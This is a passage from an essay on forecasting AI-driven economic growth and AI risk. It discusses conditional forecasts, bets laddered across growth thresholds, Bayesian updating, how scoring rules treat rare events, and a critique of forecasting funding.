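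These distributions can also hide extreme growth. When Karger and colleagues pooled individual forecasts, they capped growth at 10%, and the AI experts' 90th percentile reached the cap. The pooled results therefore cannot show how much probability those experts gave to 15% growth. Five-year averages hide short booms, since one year of 15% growth and four of 2.5% average just under 5%. Still, the average economist would probably side with Moll. Even if they are sure that rapid progress would bring 15% growth, someone who gives such progress a 14% chance by 2030 is below the bet's 20% break-even point, unless they expect the breakthrough between 2030 and 2033.

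Conditional forecasts are easy to misread when quoted without the condition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the latest results from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, 2050 as the median date. A person who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, because half of the 80% falls after that date. Superforecasters gave 2047, also on the condition that AGI arrives this century.

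Forecasters may also treat a condition as evidence of other changes. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who would worry more about AI if the United States passed strict rules on it. The forecaster may think the rules would help, but that Congress would pass them only if AI had become frightening. And only one of the three scenarios can come true, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the other two.

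### A ladder of thresholds

Bettors could get some of the benefits of a full distribution by betting on several thresholds. Suppose two people both see a 10% chance that annual growth reaches 15% in some year by 2033. The first sees a 70% chance that it exceeds 4% and a 35% chance that it exceeds 7%, while the second puts those chances at 15% and 12%. They have no reason to bet against each other on the 15% threshold, but they do on the lower two, because the first expects growth to accelerate gradually and the second expects it either to jump suddenly or to change little.

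A ladder also produces evidence sooner if its lower rungs have earlier dates. The table uses invented forecasts for two views of AI and an observer who initially considers them equally likely to be right. Each row shows how the observer's confidence in the fast-growth view would change if they learned only that result.

| US growth in some year | Fast-growth view | Ordinary view | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it does not |
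|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4% by the end of 2028 | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| Above 7% by the end of 2030 | 45% | 4% | 92% | 36% |
| Above 15% by the end of 2033 | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

If growth has not passed 4% by the end of 2028, the observer's confidence in the fast-growth view falls from 50% to 32%. If growth has not passed 15% five years later, that result alone would lower confidence from 50% to only 42%. So in the usual case, when growth passes neither threshold, the observer learns more from the 4% question.

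The observer can't simply multiply the results, because a slow 2028 already makes 7% growth by 2030 less likely. Suppose that after the first miss, the fast-growth side puts 7% at 25% and the ordinary side puts it at 2%. If growth misses that threshold too, the combined likelihood ratio is

(0.85 × 0.98) / (0.40 × 0.75) ≈ 2.8

in favour of the ordinary view, and the observer's confidence in the other falls to about 26%.

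Growth is more likely to cross a lower threshold for reasons unrelated to AI. US growth passed 4% in 2021, for example, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The lower thresholds therefore need something like the August bet's previous-peak rule. A series of growth thresholds also distinguishes only between views about growth, and the participants in the 2023 study could not agree on what even 15% growth would mean for the danger from AI.

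### Cheap answers and very rare events

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. Karger and colleagues paid economists $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, so nobody's pay depended on what the economy did. Small payments for accuracy have changed what people say in other surveys, but nobody can pay promptly for a correct forecast about 2050. The people who respond may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but the published results are adjusted for this.

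Tournaments can score forecasts, but the usual rules barely distinguish between small probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and someone says *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to their score on average. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds about 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much, although the forecast is ten times too high.

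A logarithmic score penalises forecasters by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. The same two errors then add about 0.020 and 0.007 to the penalty, so exaggerating a rare risk matters more. But no scoring rule can supply missing evidence. If one person gives each of many independent events a 1% chance and another gives 0.1%, it takes about 330 events in a row not happening for the evidence to favour the second person by 20 to 1. There is no such series for human extinction, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

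### Is forecasting overrated?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, that none of this work has been useful enough. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, made a five-figure sum on Polymarket and has won several bets about AI, so he would gain status if people valued forecasting more. He estimates that people have put thousands of person-years into forecasting, including unpaid hours on sites such as Manifold, and that funders still spend tens of millions of dollars a year on it. He argues that early grants may have been reasonable gambles on a very large benefit, but that funders have to stop when the benefit does not appear. He suspects that they continue because forecasting has become part of the culture of effective altruism.

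A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* credited prediction markets with improving the news. In 2016 several prominent outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning, and the commenter said that they now publish more sensible odds and often cite the markets directly. Defenders of the Forecasting Research Institute's work said that it had informed grant-making and interested national-security officials, but that they could not disclose many of the details. Their claims may be true, but outsiders can't check them. The critic answered that he had argued only that forecasting was not worth what funders had spent on it, not that it was useless.

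The 2023 collaboration gives both sides some support. The study would have taken about 1,200 hours if every participant had worked the median hours for their group. The best question it found should close about a twentieth of one gap by 2030. More precise estimates might not have changed what the participants wanted governments to do. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. But the study showed that people who agree explosive growth is likely can disagree about whether it would be good, which MacAskill and Moll could not have learned from their bet.
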